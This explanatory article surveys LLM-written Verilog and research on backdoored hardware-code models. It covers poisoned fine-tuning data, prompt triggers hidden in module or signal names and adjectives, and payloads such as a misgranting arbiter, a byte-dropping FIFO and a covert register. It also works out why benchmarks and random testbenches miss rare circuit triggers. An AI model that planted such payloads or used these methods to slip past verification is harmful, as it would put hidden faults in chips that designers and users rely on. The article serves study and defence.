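# Detecting Rare-Trigger Backdoors and Performance Regressions in Hardware Code Written by Language Models

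## Generated hardware code and how it is normally tested

Hardware description code describes a digital circuit in text. Engineers usually write it in Verilog at the register transfer level (RTL), where they specify which values the circuit stores and what logic computes the next ones. Software then turns the description into gates. Large language models now write such code from requests in plain English. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*, counted one study of this practice in 2020, 29 in 2024 and 66 in the first nine months of 2025.

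Researchers mostly test generated circuits by simulating them on sample inputs and checking the outputs. This can miss a circuit that misbehaves only on inputs the test never supplies. It can also miss a circuit that gives correct outputs but runs slower than it should or takes more silicon or power, or one with extra storage that copies a signal without affecting any output. Any of these problems can arise by accident or because someone tampered with the model's training data. Methods for detecting them draw on chip testing, mathematical proof, measurement of the gates and experiments on the model itself.

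### From a request to a chip

Suppose an engineer asks a model for a counter that runs from 0 to 9, starts again at 0, and signals when it stands at 9. A correct answer is short:

```verilog
module digit_counter (
  input            clk,
  input            reset,
  output reg [3:0] count,
  output           last
);
  assign last = (count == 4'd9);

  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset || last) count <= 4'd0;
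    else               count <= count + 4'd1;
endmodule
```

Here `count` is a register, a group of four one-bit storage cells (flip-flops) that hold a number. The clock, `clk`, is a signal that alternates between 0 and 1 at a steady rate, and one full alternation is a clock cycle. The `always` block describes sequential logic, which has memory. `count` changes only when `clk` goes from 0 to 1, and its new value depends on its old one. The `assign` line describes combinational logic, which has no memory, so `last` depends only on the current value of `count`.

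Both parts of the module act at the same time, unlike the lines of a Python program. In the NVIDIA study *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give this parallelism as one reason models trained mainly on software make mistakes in Verilog. In one of their sample errors, a model writes this kind of counter but makes it return to 0 after reaching 10 instead of 9, so it steps through eleven values. The code compiles, and the fault appears only when the circuit is run.

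That run is the simulation, in which a program computes every signal cycle by cycle. Engineers can fix a mistake found here by editing the Verilog and running the simulation again. Synthesis then translates the Verilog into a netlist, a list of gates and flip-flops with the connections between them. The counter needs four flip-flops and a handful of gates. Engineers can still change the Verilog and synthesize again, or tell the tool to favor speed over size. Next, place and route gives each gate a position on the silicon and draws the wires. Engineers don't know how fast the circuit will be until this step, because its speed depends on how long the wires are. To fix a fault found at this point, they either make a small patch to the netlist or change the Verilog and repeat every later step.

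The factory then prints the layout onto silicon wafers, packages the chips and tests them. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues, 2025) describes the flow in this order. Nobody can rewrite the logic of a finished chip, unless it is a field-programmable gate array, whose logic the owner can reload. The maker can discard chips with manufacturing defects and can sometimes work around a design fault in software, but correcting the circuit takes new masks and a new production run. A harmful line of Verilog is therefore cheapest to remove in the phase where simulation is the main check on it.

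### Testbenches and reference designs

A testbench is the program that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and checks its outputs. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) describes AutoBench, a tool that separately generates a driver for the inputs and a checker for the outputs. For the counter, the driver might hold `reset` at 1 for one cycle and then let the clock run for 25 more. The checker compares `count` and `last` with their expected values after each cycle.

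An engineer can write the expected values by hand or get them by running a trusted implementation, called a reference design, on the same inputs. In ChipBench, a benchmark of 45 Verilog-writing tasks, a generated circuit passes if its outputs match those of a hidden reference design throughout the test.

For simulation, Yang, Zheng and their coauthors define a design $V$ as functionally correct when $sim(V, t) = expected(t)$ for every test $t$ in a set $T$. This condition covers only the inputs tested in $T$. That hardly matters for the counter, which goes through all its normal behavior in a few dozen cycles. But an adder for two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible input pairs, about 18 billion billion, and a testbench tries a tiny sample of them. The same survey lists three other checks: whether the code compiles, how closely it resembles a known solution, and whether a mathematical proof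 shows it equivalent to a reference, which is the only one of these checks that covers all inputs.

### Delay, area and power

Chip designers want circuits with low delay, area and power as well as correct outputs. Delay is the time a signal needs to pass through the slowest chain of gates between one register and the next. It sets the shortest workable clock cycle, because each register must receive its new value before the clock rises again. Area is the amount of silicon the circuit occupies, and it largely determines the cost per chip. Power is the energy the circuit uses per second, which affects battery life and heat.

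In *ChipArc*, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) show how much these can vary between circuits that pass the same tests. They had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, write a small accelerator for RSA encryption, and its first version passed all five of the benchmark's simulation tests. The model then proposed changes one at a time, and the researchers kept a change only if synthesis and timing tools measured an improvement and the correctness checks still passed.

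| Measured quantity | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Gate area after synthesis | 6,867 µm² | 2,223 µm² |
| Shortest clock period achieved | 20.35 ns | 1.47 ns |
| Energy per transaction | 0.785 nJ | 0.130 nJ |

Wang and colleagues stress that the starting design was naive, so the gains over an expert's circuit would be smaller or absent. But both versions receive the same pass mark on the benchmark, even though one needs a clock period almost fourteen times as long.

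### Training data, backdoors and Trojans

Developers build most models that write hardware code by fine-tuning a general model, which means training it further on a smaller set of specialized examples. Far less Verilog than C or Python is public, so developers use what they can find. Ghimire and colleagues describe two such models. VeriGen's developers collected Verilog from many open-source repositories. VeriCoder's developers later trained their model on more than 125,000 examples produced by repeatedly generating, simulating and repairing code.

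Recent training pipelines have more layers. In *iCoder-27B*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on 28,952 worked solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. About 18,000 of these were for hardware tasks. An AI agent chose most of the training steps.

Such data is hard to trace to its source. Anyone can publish a repository, and an account name does not prove who wrote the files in it. People copy files between projects and lose the history. Once a model has rewritten an example or written a new description for it, few traces of the source remain. The user often receives only the finished model. Builders filter their examples, commonly by keeping those that pass simulation, but this checks function, not origin. Scarcity probably makes the problem worse, since a few tampered files are a larger share of a small collection.

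Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026), in *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*, treat fine-tuning on public repositories as a route for poisoning, the deliberate insertion of harmful training examples. Poisoning can produce a backdoored model, which writes harmful code when the request contains a certain word, name or construct (the prompt trigger) and behaves normally otherwise.

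A hardware Trojan, by contrast, is a malicious change to the circuit itself. It has a circuit trigger, which is an input value, internal state or sequence that activates the harmful logic, and a payload, which is the resulting effect, such as a wrong output, a leak or a stall. A Trojan in the counter would let it count correctly until the trigger condition occurred, perhaps years after manufacture, and would then make it skip a number.

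A backdoored model can make hardware slower without inserting a Trojan. In one demonstration that Knechtel and colleagues review, the poisoned model sometimes produced a slow type of adder instead of a fast one. This adder always adds correctly, and it has no circuit trigger because it is always slow.

### How benchmarks score a model

The field mainly uses three benchmarks. VerilogEval's original "Human" set and its version 2 each have 156 tasks, and each task pairs a written description of a single small module with a testbench. Version 2 has two forms, which *RTL-Interact* (2026) reports separately. In code completion, the model continues a module from its opening lines, and in specification-to-RTL, it works from the description. RTLLM's tasks involve somewhat larger single modules, and its version 2.0 has 50 designs, according to *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally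 Verified Hardware Designs* (2026).

CVDP is broader, with 783 human-written problems in 13 categories, according to *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The tasks include writing new modules, changing existing code, debugging, writing testbenches, and answering technical questions. In 617 of the problems, the model gets everything in one prompt. The other 166 are small repositories in which an agent can open files and run tools. For the code-writing tasks that Wang and colleagues ran, a design passes if it completes every part of a hidden test program. CVDP supplies no reference designs for these tasks, which limits what an outsider can check.

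The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task passes the testbench. Evaluators sample $n$ attempts per task, count the $c$ that pass, and average over tasks. *VClare* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$, all fail. If 4 of 10 attempts at a task pass, the formula gives $1 - 6/10 = 0.4$ for $k = 1$, which is the share of attempts that passed, and $1 - 6/252 \approx 0.98$ for $k = 5$. The same model can therefore score 40% or 98% on the same task depending on $k$, and a pass@5 score is of little use to someone who takes the first answer. Neither score measures delay, area or power, and a circuit containing a Trojan counts as a pass if the testbench never triggers the Trojan.

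### Scores in late 2026

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that the best models had plateaued on VerilogEval-Human. They gave 17 models ten attempts at each task, without tools or feedback. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with a pass@1 of 90.8%.

Newer models have barely changed that number on a first draft. In *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate*, Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in November at exactly 90.8% on the same tasks, but they allowed it up to two repairs of compilation errors, and Claude Opus 4.6 did not have that help. Yang, Lyu and their team recorded 91.4% for GPT-5.5 on VerilogEval's code-completion tasks, which is higher by about one task in 156, under different conditions.

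The plateau disappears when models get feedback. When Pan and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol write its own testbenches and revise its code, it reached 93.4%. Systems that can run the benchmark's own tests while they work score even higher. *VeriTrace* (Liu and Yu, 2026) reached 100% on version 2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 81.4% as a single agent.

| Benchmark | First draft | Repair with self-written tests | Repair with the benchmark's own tests |
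|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval-Human | GPT-5.6 Sol 90.8%, Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol 93.4%, Pan and colleagues | – |
| VerilogEval v2 | GPT-5.6 Sol 90.3%, Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol 93.1%, Pan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 100%, Liu and Yu |
| RTLLM v2.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol 81.3%, Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol 86.7%, Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.3 100%, Yu and colleagues |
| CVDP, 302 single-prompt coding tasks | Kimi K3 60.3%, Wang and colleagues | – | Kimi K3 94.7%, Wang and colleagues |

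Problems with the VerilogEval benchmark may explain part of the plateau. Liu and colleagues attribute it to a gap in knowledge, because 4.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts, the equivalent of six or seven tasks, failed the testbench on tasks that it never solved in ten tries. But *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) excludes seven of the benchmark's 156 tasks as having issues of their own, and its system solves all the others within five attempts.

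The high scores may also overstate how well models can design hardware, because the models may have seen the test problems in training. Knechtel and colleagues cite an audit that found signs of VerilogEval's problems in the training data of most commercial models, at rates near 100%.

The perfect scores show that a model can keep revising until a given set of tests passes, but a circuit that passes can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues found 31 functionally wrong designs among 448 that had passed CVDP's tests. Yu and colleagues, whose system reached 100% on nine CVDP categories, write that they do not regard hardware design by agents as solved.

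### Use in industry

According to Ghimire and colleagues, hardware designed with language models first reached tapeout (the release of a finished layout to the factory) in 2023, though people still had to do much of the work.

By late 2026 the large vendors of chip design software were selling agents for this work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) collects their claims. Cadence reports productivity gains of up to ten times on selected design and verification tasks, and says one validation loop shrank from five weeks to less than a day. Synopsys reports producing validated RTL up to 50 times faster in a demonstration. These vendor figures cover particular tasks, whose baselines, staffing and acceptance criteria may differ, and none measures the schedule of a whole chip. They also don't show how much of the RTL in shipping products came from a model, or what checks beyond simulation that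 code went through.

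## Triggers in the prompt and triggers in the circuit

A backdoored model does harm only if an engineer's request contains the prompt trigger and the finished circuit then receives an input that satisfies the circuit trigger. "Rare trigger" can mean a prompt trigger that few engineers' requests contain or a circuit trigger that few of the circuit's inputs satisfy, and a test can miss either kind.

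Papers use "trigger" and "payload" in different ways. *RTL-Breaker* (Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) says in a footnote that "trigger" means only the trigger in the prompt. Its "payload" is the whole malicious change to the code, including any condition that sets it off. Engineers who study hardware Trojans normally use "trigger" for the condition inside the circuit.

Some payloads, such as the slow adder, are always active and have no circuit trigger.

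A benchmark score can reveal a backdoor only if both steps happen during the test. Suppose a share $p$ of the benchmark's prompts contain the prompt trigger, and the model writes the payload for a share $a$ of those, which is the attack success rate. Let $c$ be the chance that the testbench then catches the payload. For this, its inputs must satisfy any circuit trigger, and the wrong value must reach an output that it checks. If the model would otherwise pass a share $s$ of its attempts, then roughly

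$$\text{pass@1} \approx s\,(1 - p\,a\,c)$$

This treats the payload as equally likely in code that would pass and code that would fail. For a model with $s = 0.40$ and $a = 0.9$, and with the prompt trigger in every prompt, the score falls to 4% if the testbench always catches the payload. If the testbench catches one payload in a hundred, the score is 39.6%, a drop nobody would notice. If no prompt contains the trigger, the score stays at 40% however good the testbench is.

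Unlike someone evaluating a model, an engineer checking one circuit needs to consider only $c$, because the model has already written the code.

### The RTL-Breaker attacks

In a 2025 DATE conference paper, Mankali and colleagues were the first to demonstrate a backdoor in a model that writes hardware code. Their attacker controls part of the training data, for example by owning public repositories or tampering with a company's internal collection, but does not control how the developer trains the model.

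The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on Verilog from VeriGen's training corpus. They poisoned 4–5% of the samples, for example by mixing 4 or 5 poisoned memory modules with 95 clean ones. Each of their five case studies involved ten designs, and the paper describes one example from each study.

| Circuit | Location of the prompt trigger | Harmful effect | When the effect occurs |
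|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit adder | A word in the request | Slow design, correct sums | Always |
| Priority encoder | Words shared with a code comment | Wrong output | One of 16 input values |
| Round-robin arbiter | The module's name | Wrong grant | One of 16 request values |
| FIFO buffer | The name of a signal | Lost data | One of 256 byte values |
| Memory | The choice of clock edge | Wrong data | One of 256 addresses |

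A round-robin arbiter shares a resource, such as a bus, among several requesters by giving each a turn. This one has four requesters, numbered 0 to 3, and a two-bit counter that advances the turn on every clock cycle. If the requester whose turn it is has no active request, the arbiter grants the resource to the next one that does. The payload activates when requesters 0, 2 and 3 are all requesting the resource and requester 1 is not. It then always grants the resource to requester 2.

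| Requester whose turn it is | Correct grant | Grant with the payload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

So the payload changes the grant in only 2 of the 64 combinations of turn and request. A test that checks only whether the winner had made a request would miss the error, because requester 2 had made one. The test has to check whose turn it was.

The FIFO is a queue that returns data in the order it arrived. When one particular byte value arrives, the harmful code moves on to the next slot without storing the byte. The count of stored items still goes up, so the "full" and "empty" signals look normal. A later read of the skipped slot returns whatever it held before. In the memory, a read from the highest address returns a fixed value instead of the stored one.

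Mankali and colleagues write that the backdoored model adds its malicious logic "systematically and reliably", but they give no attack success rate. Some of their printed code also has faults unrelated to the attack. The memory module would not compile, because it tests `write_enable` and `read_enable` but declares those signals as `write_en` and `read_en`. The priority encoder, which should report the highest-priority active input, is wrong for several combinations of two or more active inputs. An ordinary check would reject both modules with or without the payload. The listings illustrate what a payload looks like, but they are weak evidence that the model's harmful output would survive testing.

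### Why the benchmark score hardly changed

The researchers ran the backdoored models on VerilogEval, with ten attempts at each task. Pass@1 was 0.97 times the clean model's score in the arbiter case and 0.95 times in the FIFO case. They conclude that VerilogEval "could not detect the malicious payload". The paper gives only these ratios, but if the clean model had scored 40%, the drops would equal about two and three tasks out of 156.

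Mankali and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that functional checks can't detect a payload that affects only performance. This is right for the slow adder, but the arbiter and FIFO payloads change outputs. The second is that the benchmark's prompts lack the rare words that act as triggers, which fits the arbiter and FIFO cases much better.

The benchmark's design makes it almost certain that the backdoors did not activate. *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) gives the model a description and the opening lines of the module, which name it `top_module` and list its inputs and outputs. An optional instruction tells the model not to write these lines. A backdoor triggered by a certain module name therefore cannot activate, and one triggered by a certain signal name could activate only if a task happened to use that name. In the formula, $p$ is zero or very close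 to it, so the scores contain no information about $a$ or $c$. The small losses are either noise or a side effect that the poisoned training has on ordinary code.

The memory backdoor may be an exception, because its trigger is a choice of clock edge and VerilogEval's descriptions specify clock edges. But the paper gives no pass rate for that case.

Would the testbench have caught the arbiter if the model had written it? Almost certainly, provided it compared the grants with a correct reference design. An exhaustive simulation holds each of the 16 request values for four cycles, so that every requester has its turn, and finishes in 64 cycles. Random inputs would nearly always find the fault too. Liu and colleagues combine hand-written patterns with random ones that run from a few hundred cycles for simple problems to several thousand for complex ones. In 300 random cycles, the turn belongs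 to requester 0 or 3 in half of them, and each of those 150 cycles has a 1 in 16 chance of the harmful request value. The chance of missing the fault is

$$\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{150} \approx 0.00006$$

or about 1 in 16,000.

The FIFO payload is harder to trigger by chance. A test that writes 300 random bytes has a 31% chance of never using the value that the circuit drops. A test that writes all 256 byte values and reads them back is certain to find it, and the same approach works for the memory's addresses.

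Mankali and colleagues do not report running the triggered arbiters or FIFOs through a testbench for those circuits, which would have measured $c$ directly. They acknowledge that a normal design flow includes testing and comparison with a reference model, and that an attacker would need rarer circuit triggers to get past it, but they leave such triggers to future work. Their experiments are good evidence that a backdoored model can score normally on a benchmark with ordinary prompts. They provide little evidence about whether a company's usual checks would stop the resulting circuit.

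### Triggers in every prompt

In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (February 2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues put a prompt trigger into every task of two benchmarks, a step missing from RTL-Breaker's evaluation. The benchmarks were VerilogEval v2 and ResBench, a set of 56 more realistic designs. They fine-tuned three open models, each with about seven billion parameters, on roughly 12,000 examples, 5% of which were poisoned. They used three kinds of prompt trigger: an odd token, a harmless-looking sentence, and an adjective modeled on RTL-Breaker.

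The payload was a covert register that copies one of the module's inputs and affects no output. The researchers knew its exact form, so they could count how often it appeared by searching the generated code. The table shows averages over the three kinds of trigger, before any defence was applied. The "clean" columns show results for models trained without poisoned data, on prompts without triggers.

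| Model | VerilogEval v2 pass@1, clean | VerilogEval v2 pass@1, poisoned | Attack success | ResBench pass@1, clean | ResBench pass@1, poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 35.3% | 35.9% | 88.9% | 48.2% | 51.2% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 42.3% | 41.9% | 86.5% | 51.8% | 50.1% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41.7% | 45.9% | 92.1% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 94.1% |

Attacks on VerilogEval succeeded about 89% of the time, and pass@1 changed by at most 4.3 points, a gain. Chance could explain that change, since a score near 42% from one attempt at each of 156 tasks has a standard error of about four points. Here $p$ is 1 and $a$ is about 0.9, but $c$ is zero because the register never changes an output, so longer simulations would not reveal it.

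Yang and colleagues read the steady pass rates as support for the hypothesis that attackers put triggers in words that don't affect the circuit's function, such as adjectives about quality. If a trigger altered the functional request, they reason, testbenches would fail and pass@1 would drop. But the payload alone is enough to explain the steady scores. A model that responded to the same adjective with RTL-Breaker's faulty arbiter would lose points on an arbiter task, even though the trigger would still be unrelated to function. RTL-Breaker also used triggers in a module name, a signal name and a choice of clock edge. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker leaves the module's opening lines alone, so their experiments don't cover the two triggers in names, which matters for defences that rely on the hypothesis.

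### Mostly poisoned training data

A third study, *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, August 2026), found a large drop in pass rates. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 10,000 examples, 8,000 of which contained Trojans. Another language model wrote the Trojans into clean designs, with instructions to keep normal behavior intact and make the harmful logic act only under rare conditions. The Trojans fell into four categories: changed function, leaked information, denial of service and worse performance. The researchers checked a subset by hand.

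The last column below applies the formula, assuming that every benchmark prompt led to a Trojan as often as the attack prompts did. It shows how often the testbench would then have had to catch the Trojan to account for the whole loss.

| Model | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, poisoned | Attack success | Required catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.05% | 19.23% | 91% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 41.67% | 17.94% | 94% | 61% |
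| CodeV-R1 | 57.05% | 29.48% | 68% | 71% |
| Code Llama-13B | 35.89% | 21.15% | 93% | 44% |

Catch rates this high are unlikely if the Trojans act only under rare conditions. They probably arose both because many of the Trojans did not need rare conditions to act and because the training damaged the models' general ability to write Verilog.

The Trojans seem to have turned up in ordinary answers. The paper describes no word or phrase that marked the poisoned examples, although its threat model mentions triggers in the prompt. When four out of five training examples contain a Trojan and nothing in the request separates them from the rest, the model is likely to produce Trojans on benchmark prompts too. Functional changes were also the most common type of successful attack, and a testbench can catch those.

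There is also evidence of general damage, especially in CodeV-R1. Later retraining on clean data, guided by a small trusted model, cut CodeV-R1's attack success from 68% to 16%, but its pass@1 rose only from 29.48% to 31.41%, far below the original 57.05%. If Trojans that failed the tests had caused most of the loss, removing them should have restored most of the score. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score, by contrast, rose to 45.51%, well above its original, so the retraining did more than undo the attack.

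Comparison with the original models cannot separate these causes. A better control would be the same models fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples from a similar source. Yang and colleagues had a control of this kind, which is one reason to trust their flat pass rates more than RTLGuard's exact losses. RTLGuard's attack success rates are also less reliable, because they come from a language model that labeled each circuit clean or Trojan, and the paper does not report how often that model flagged code from the original models.

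*SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the same university, suggests that a model can have a high attack success rate without a low benchmark score. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and CodeLlama-13B on about 1,000 clean and Trojan designs, in unstated proportions. Attacks then succeeded for 94% and 96% of prompts that contained a trigger, close to the RTLGuard figures for the same two models. But pass@1 on VerilogEval was 37.1% and 32.6%, compared with 17.94% and 21.15% in RTLGuard. The benchmark settings may differ, and SafeTune has no clean control either. One of its models also has the same pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 scores before and after the training data was filtered, which would be surprising for two separately trained models.

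Yang's results and RTLGuard's differ for at least two reasons. Yang and colleagues used a payload that no testbench could catch, and 95% of their training examples were ordinary, correct code. RTLGuard's models were trained mostly on altered code, some of which changed what the circuit did. A falling pass rate may expose such heavy poisoning, but only to someone who knows what the model scored before it was poisoned. A user who downloads the finished model and sees a 19% pass rate may conclude that it is simply weak.

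### How much poisoned data is enough

An outsider who publishes a few tampered repositories couldn't reach a share of 80%, but a supplier who controls the whole training process could. RTLGuard's threat model includes such a supplier. Design houses may want to run a specialized model on their own machines for reasons such as keeping their designs private, and they often can't verify how somebody else trained it.

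Outsiders can succeed with much less poisoned data. Yang and colleagues varied the poisoned share of a 12,000-example dataset for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Attack success on VerilogEval v2 was 45.5% with 1% poisoned data (about 120 examples) and 97.0% with 10% (about 1,200). Because the dataset size stayed the same, the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters.

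For general language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the larger datasets contained far more clean text. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. If it holds for Verilog, collecting more clean code won't protect a developer whose data already contains enough poisoned files.

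More clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that another model had written while instructed to answer in German. These poisoned lists contained no German, and every request for them mentioned a certain name. The trained model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, requested without the name or the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned the name, and never otherwise. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned, and disappeared when all or none were.

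Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, which a simplified version can illustrate. Let $w_{\text{task}}$ be how strongly the model links the behavior to the task, and $w_{\text{trigger}}$ how strongly it links it to the trigger. Poisoned examples contain both, so they require only that

$$w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}} = 1$$

Many combinations satisfy this, and training favors simple solutions, which here rely on the task. A clean example contains the task but neither the trigger nor the behavior, so it requires $w_{\text{task}} = 0$. The trigger alone must then account for the behavior.

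This would also help explain RTLGuard's results. With few clean examples for contrast, a model may link Trojans to the task of writing Verilog and put them into benchmark answers. With 95% clean examples, it is more likely to link them to the prompt trigger. Nobody has tested this on hardware code. One important difference is that poisoned Verilog contains the harmful code explicitly, so a model can learn to write it without relying on clean data, as RTLGuard's models did.

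A developer might audit a suspicious collection by fine-tuning a trial model on it, find no backdoor, and add the collection to a larger set. Clarke and colleagues show that the combined set can produce a backdoor even when the trial finds none. In their German experiment, the effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples and clean data that resembled the poisoned data. Unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect on its own.

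Poisoned data can also enter a model's training before anyone fine-tunes it to write hardware code. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The largest model, with four billion parameters, produced the attacker's command in about 92% of triggered tests.

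That figure is not comparable with Yang's 89%. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, the researchers sampled 32 answers per test and counted a success if any contained the command. If each answer independently had about an 8% chance of containing it, that would produce a 92.7% success rate. Even so, the clean second stage did not remove the backdoor. A hardware developer who starts from a poisoned general model may inherit its backdoors, although Zhang's experiment involved computer commands, not circuits.

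In both Zhang's and Yang's experiments, larger models were easier to poison. Yang and colleagues' attacks succeeded on average 78.6% of the time against a model with half a billion parameters and 94.2% of the time against one with 14 billion. All the hardware experiments used small open models, and all of these except CodeV-R1 fail more than half of VerilogEval's tasks. None tested the frontier models that now pass about 90%. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model, but the companies that train the largest ones may filter their data more carefully.

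### Whether anyone has done this outside research

The hardware studies report no case of a poisoned Verilog model outside research. When Knechtel and colleagues reviewed the field in May 2026, their example of a backdoor attack was RTL-Breaker, a demonstration some of them had built. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the usual benchmarks would not reveal such a model and a company that found one might not announce it.

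Reports from neighboring areas suggest that there is both interest in poisoning models and opportunity to do it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security article from November, describes poisoned datasets and model files as ways to take over software coding agents. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer in Manchester, who poisoned an openly available model in about an hour for less than $100. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who hope to make chatbots useless by corrupting their training data. Spoiling general models in this way is quite different from planting a particular fault in a circuit.

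An attacker who wants a working fault in a real chip faces several more obstacles. A model developer has to train on the poisoned files, and an engineer at the target company has to use the prompt trigger, which an outsider can't control. The circuit then has to pass the company's verification, and the attacker has to gain something from the chip. RTL-Breaker's arbiter would misbehave whenever three particular requesters were busy, so users might notice unfair delays even without an attacker's involvement. A covert register is much harder to notice, but the attacker would still need a way to read what it stores, for example by measuring the chip's power use.

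Published experiments support the early part of this chain far better than the rest. Several groups have planted backdoors that respond to prompt triggers in most attempts. None of the hardware studies here followed a circuit from a poisoned model through a company's full verification process and into a chip. The risk is probably highest for a team that downloads a specialized model of unknown origin and relies on a short simulation to check its code, because the supplier can choose all of the training data and the code goes through few other checks before the design is finished.

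## What a passed testbench shows about rare inputs

Once a model has written a harmful circuit, whether the testbench catches it depends on $c$, the chance that the testbench reaches the fault and checks an output that the fault changes. A short calculation shows how often random inputs reach a fault. For other inputs, engineers rely on coverage reports, which list the parts of a circuit that a simulation exercised.

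### How many random tests a rare value needs

Suppose a circuit misbehaves on a share $p$ of its possible inputs, and the testbench picks each input at random, independently of the others. One test misses the fault with probability $1-p$, so the chance that $n$ tests all miss it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

For a 95% chance of detection, this must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

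The approximation works for small $p$, because $\ln(1-p)$ is then close to $-p$ and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$. If the circuit trigger is one particular $k$-bit value, then $p = 1/2^k$, and each extra bit doubles the number of tests needed. Raising the detection probability from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more tests.

| Width of the trigger value | Random tests for 95% detection | Time at a million tests a second | Chance that 1,000 tests find it |
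|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 47 | Under a millisecond | Practically certain |
| 8 bits | 766 | Under a millisecond | 98% |
| 16 bits | About 196,000 | 0.2 seconds | 1.5% |
| 32 bits | About 13 billion | 3.6 hours | 1 in 4.3 million |
| 64 bits | About 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.75 million years | 1 in 18 million billion |

The last column describes a real testbench, because *ChipBench* (2026) compares generated code with its reference designs on 1,000 random inputs. The payloads printed in *RTL-Breaker* (Mankali et al.) depend on 4 or 8 bits, so 1,000 random inputs would usually trigger them. A patient engineer testing a small module could hit a 32-bit value, though a million tests a second is fast for simulating a large design. Even at that rate, a thousand machines would need 1,750 years to hit a 64-bit value.

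By the same formula, if 1,000 independent random tests all pass, the share of failing inputs is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, since a larger share would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such runs. A circuit that fails on one value in $2^{32}$ is well within that bound. Such a bound may be enough for an accidental fault in, say, a video decoder, but it doesn't help against an attacker who knows the failing value and can send it on purpose.

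For a narrow signal, trying every value is more efficient than using random inputs. Testing all 256 values of a byte takes a third as many tests as the 766 random tests in the table. Engineers also write tests for values where mistakes tend to occur, such as zero, the maximum and the point where a counter wraps around. Such tests would trigger the fault in RTL-Breaker's memory, which misbehaves at the highest address. But an attacker can plant a fault away from these values, so hand-picked tests are less reliable for finding planted faults than accidental ones.

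### Sequences, counters and internal state

The table assumes that the trigger is a single input value. A trigger can also be a sequence of values, which random tests can easily miss even when the input is narrow. For example, on an 8-bit input, a trigger of four specific bytes in consecutive cycles totals 32 bits, so a random test needs billions of cycles to find it.

One VerilogEval task shows how random tests can miss errors on rare inputs even when nobody has tampered with the circuit. The circuit controls a game character that walks, digs and falls, and that must "splat" when it lands after a long fall. *CktFormalizer* (2026) prints part of the testbench, which is written to keep the character in the air for 21 clock cycles. If the testbench instead set "ground" or "no ground" at random in each cycle, only about one in 4,000 runs of 1,000 cycles would contain a fall that long, so a single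 run would almost certainly miss an error in the long fall. One generated circuit failed this task, disagreeing with the reference in 44 of 1,003 samples.

Counters cause a different difficulty. Suppose a fault appears only after a circuit has run for $2^{20}$ cycles, about a million, since its last reset. A testbench that resets the circuit every 1,000 cycles will never find it, even after a billion runs, because no run is long enough to trigger it. A single run slightly longer than $2^{20}$ cycles finds it every time. Such a fault is rare only in simulation, since a chip with a one-gigahertz clock reaches $2^{20}$ cycles in about a millisecond.

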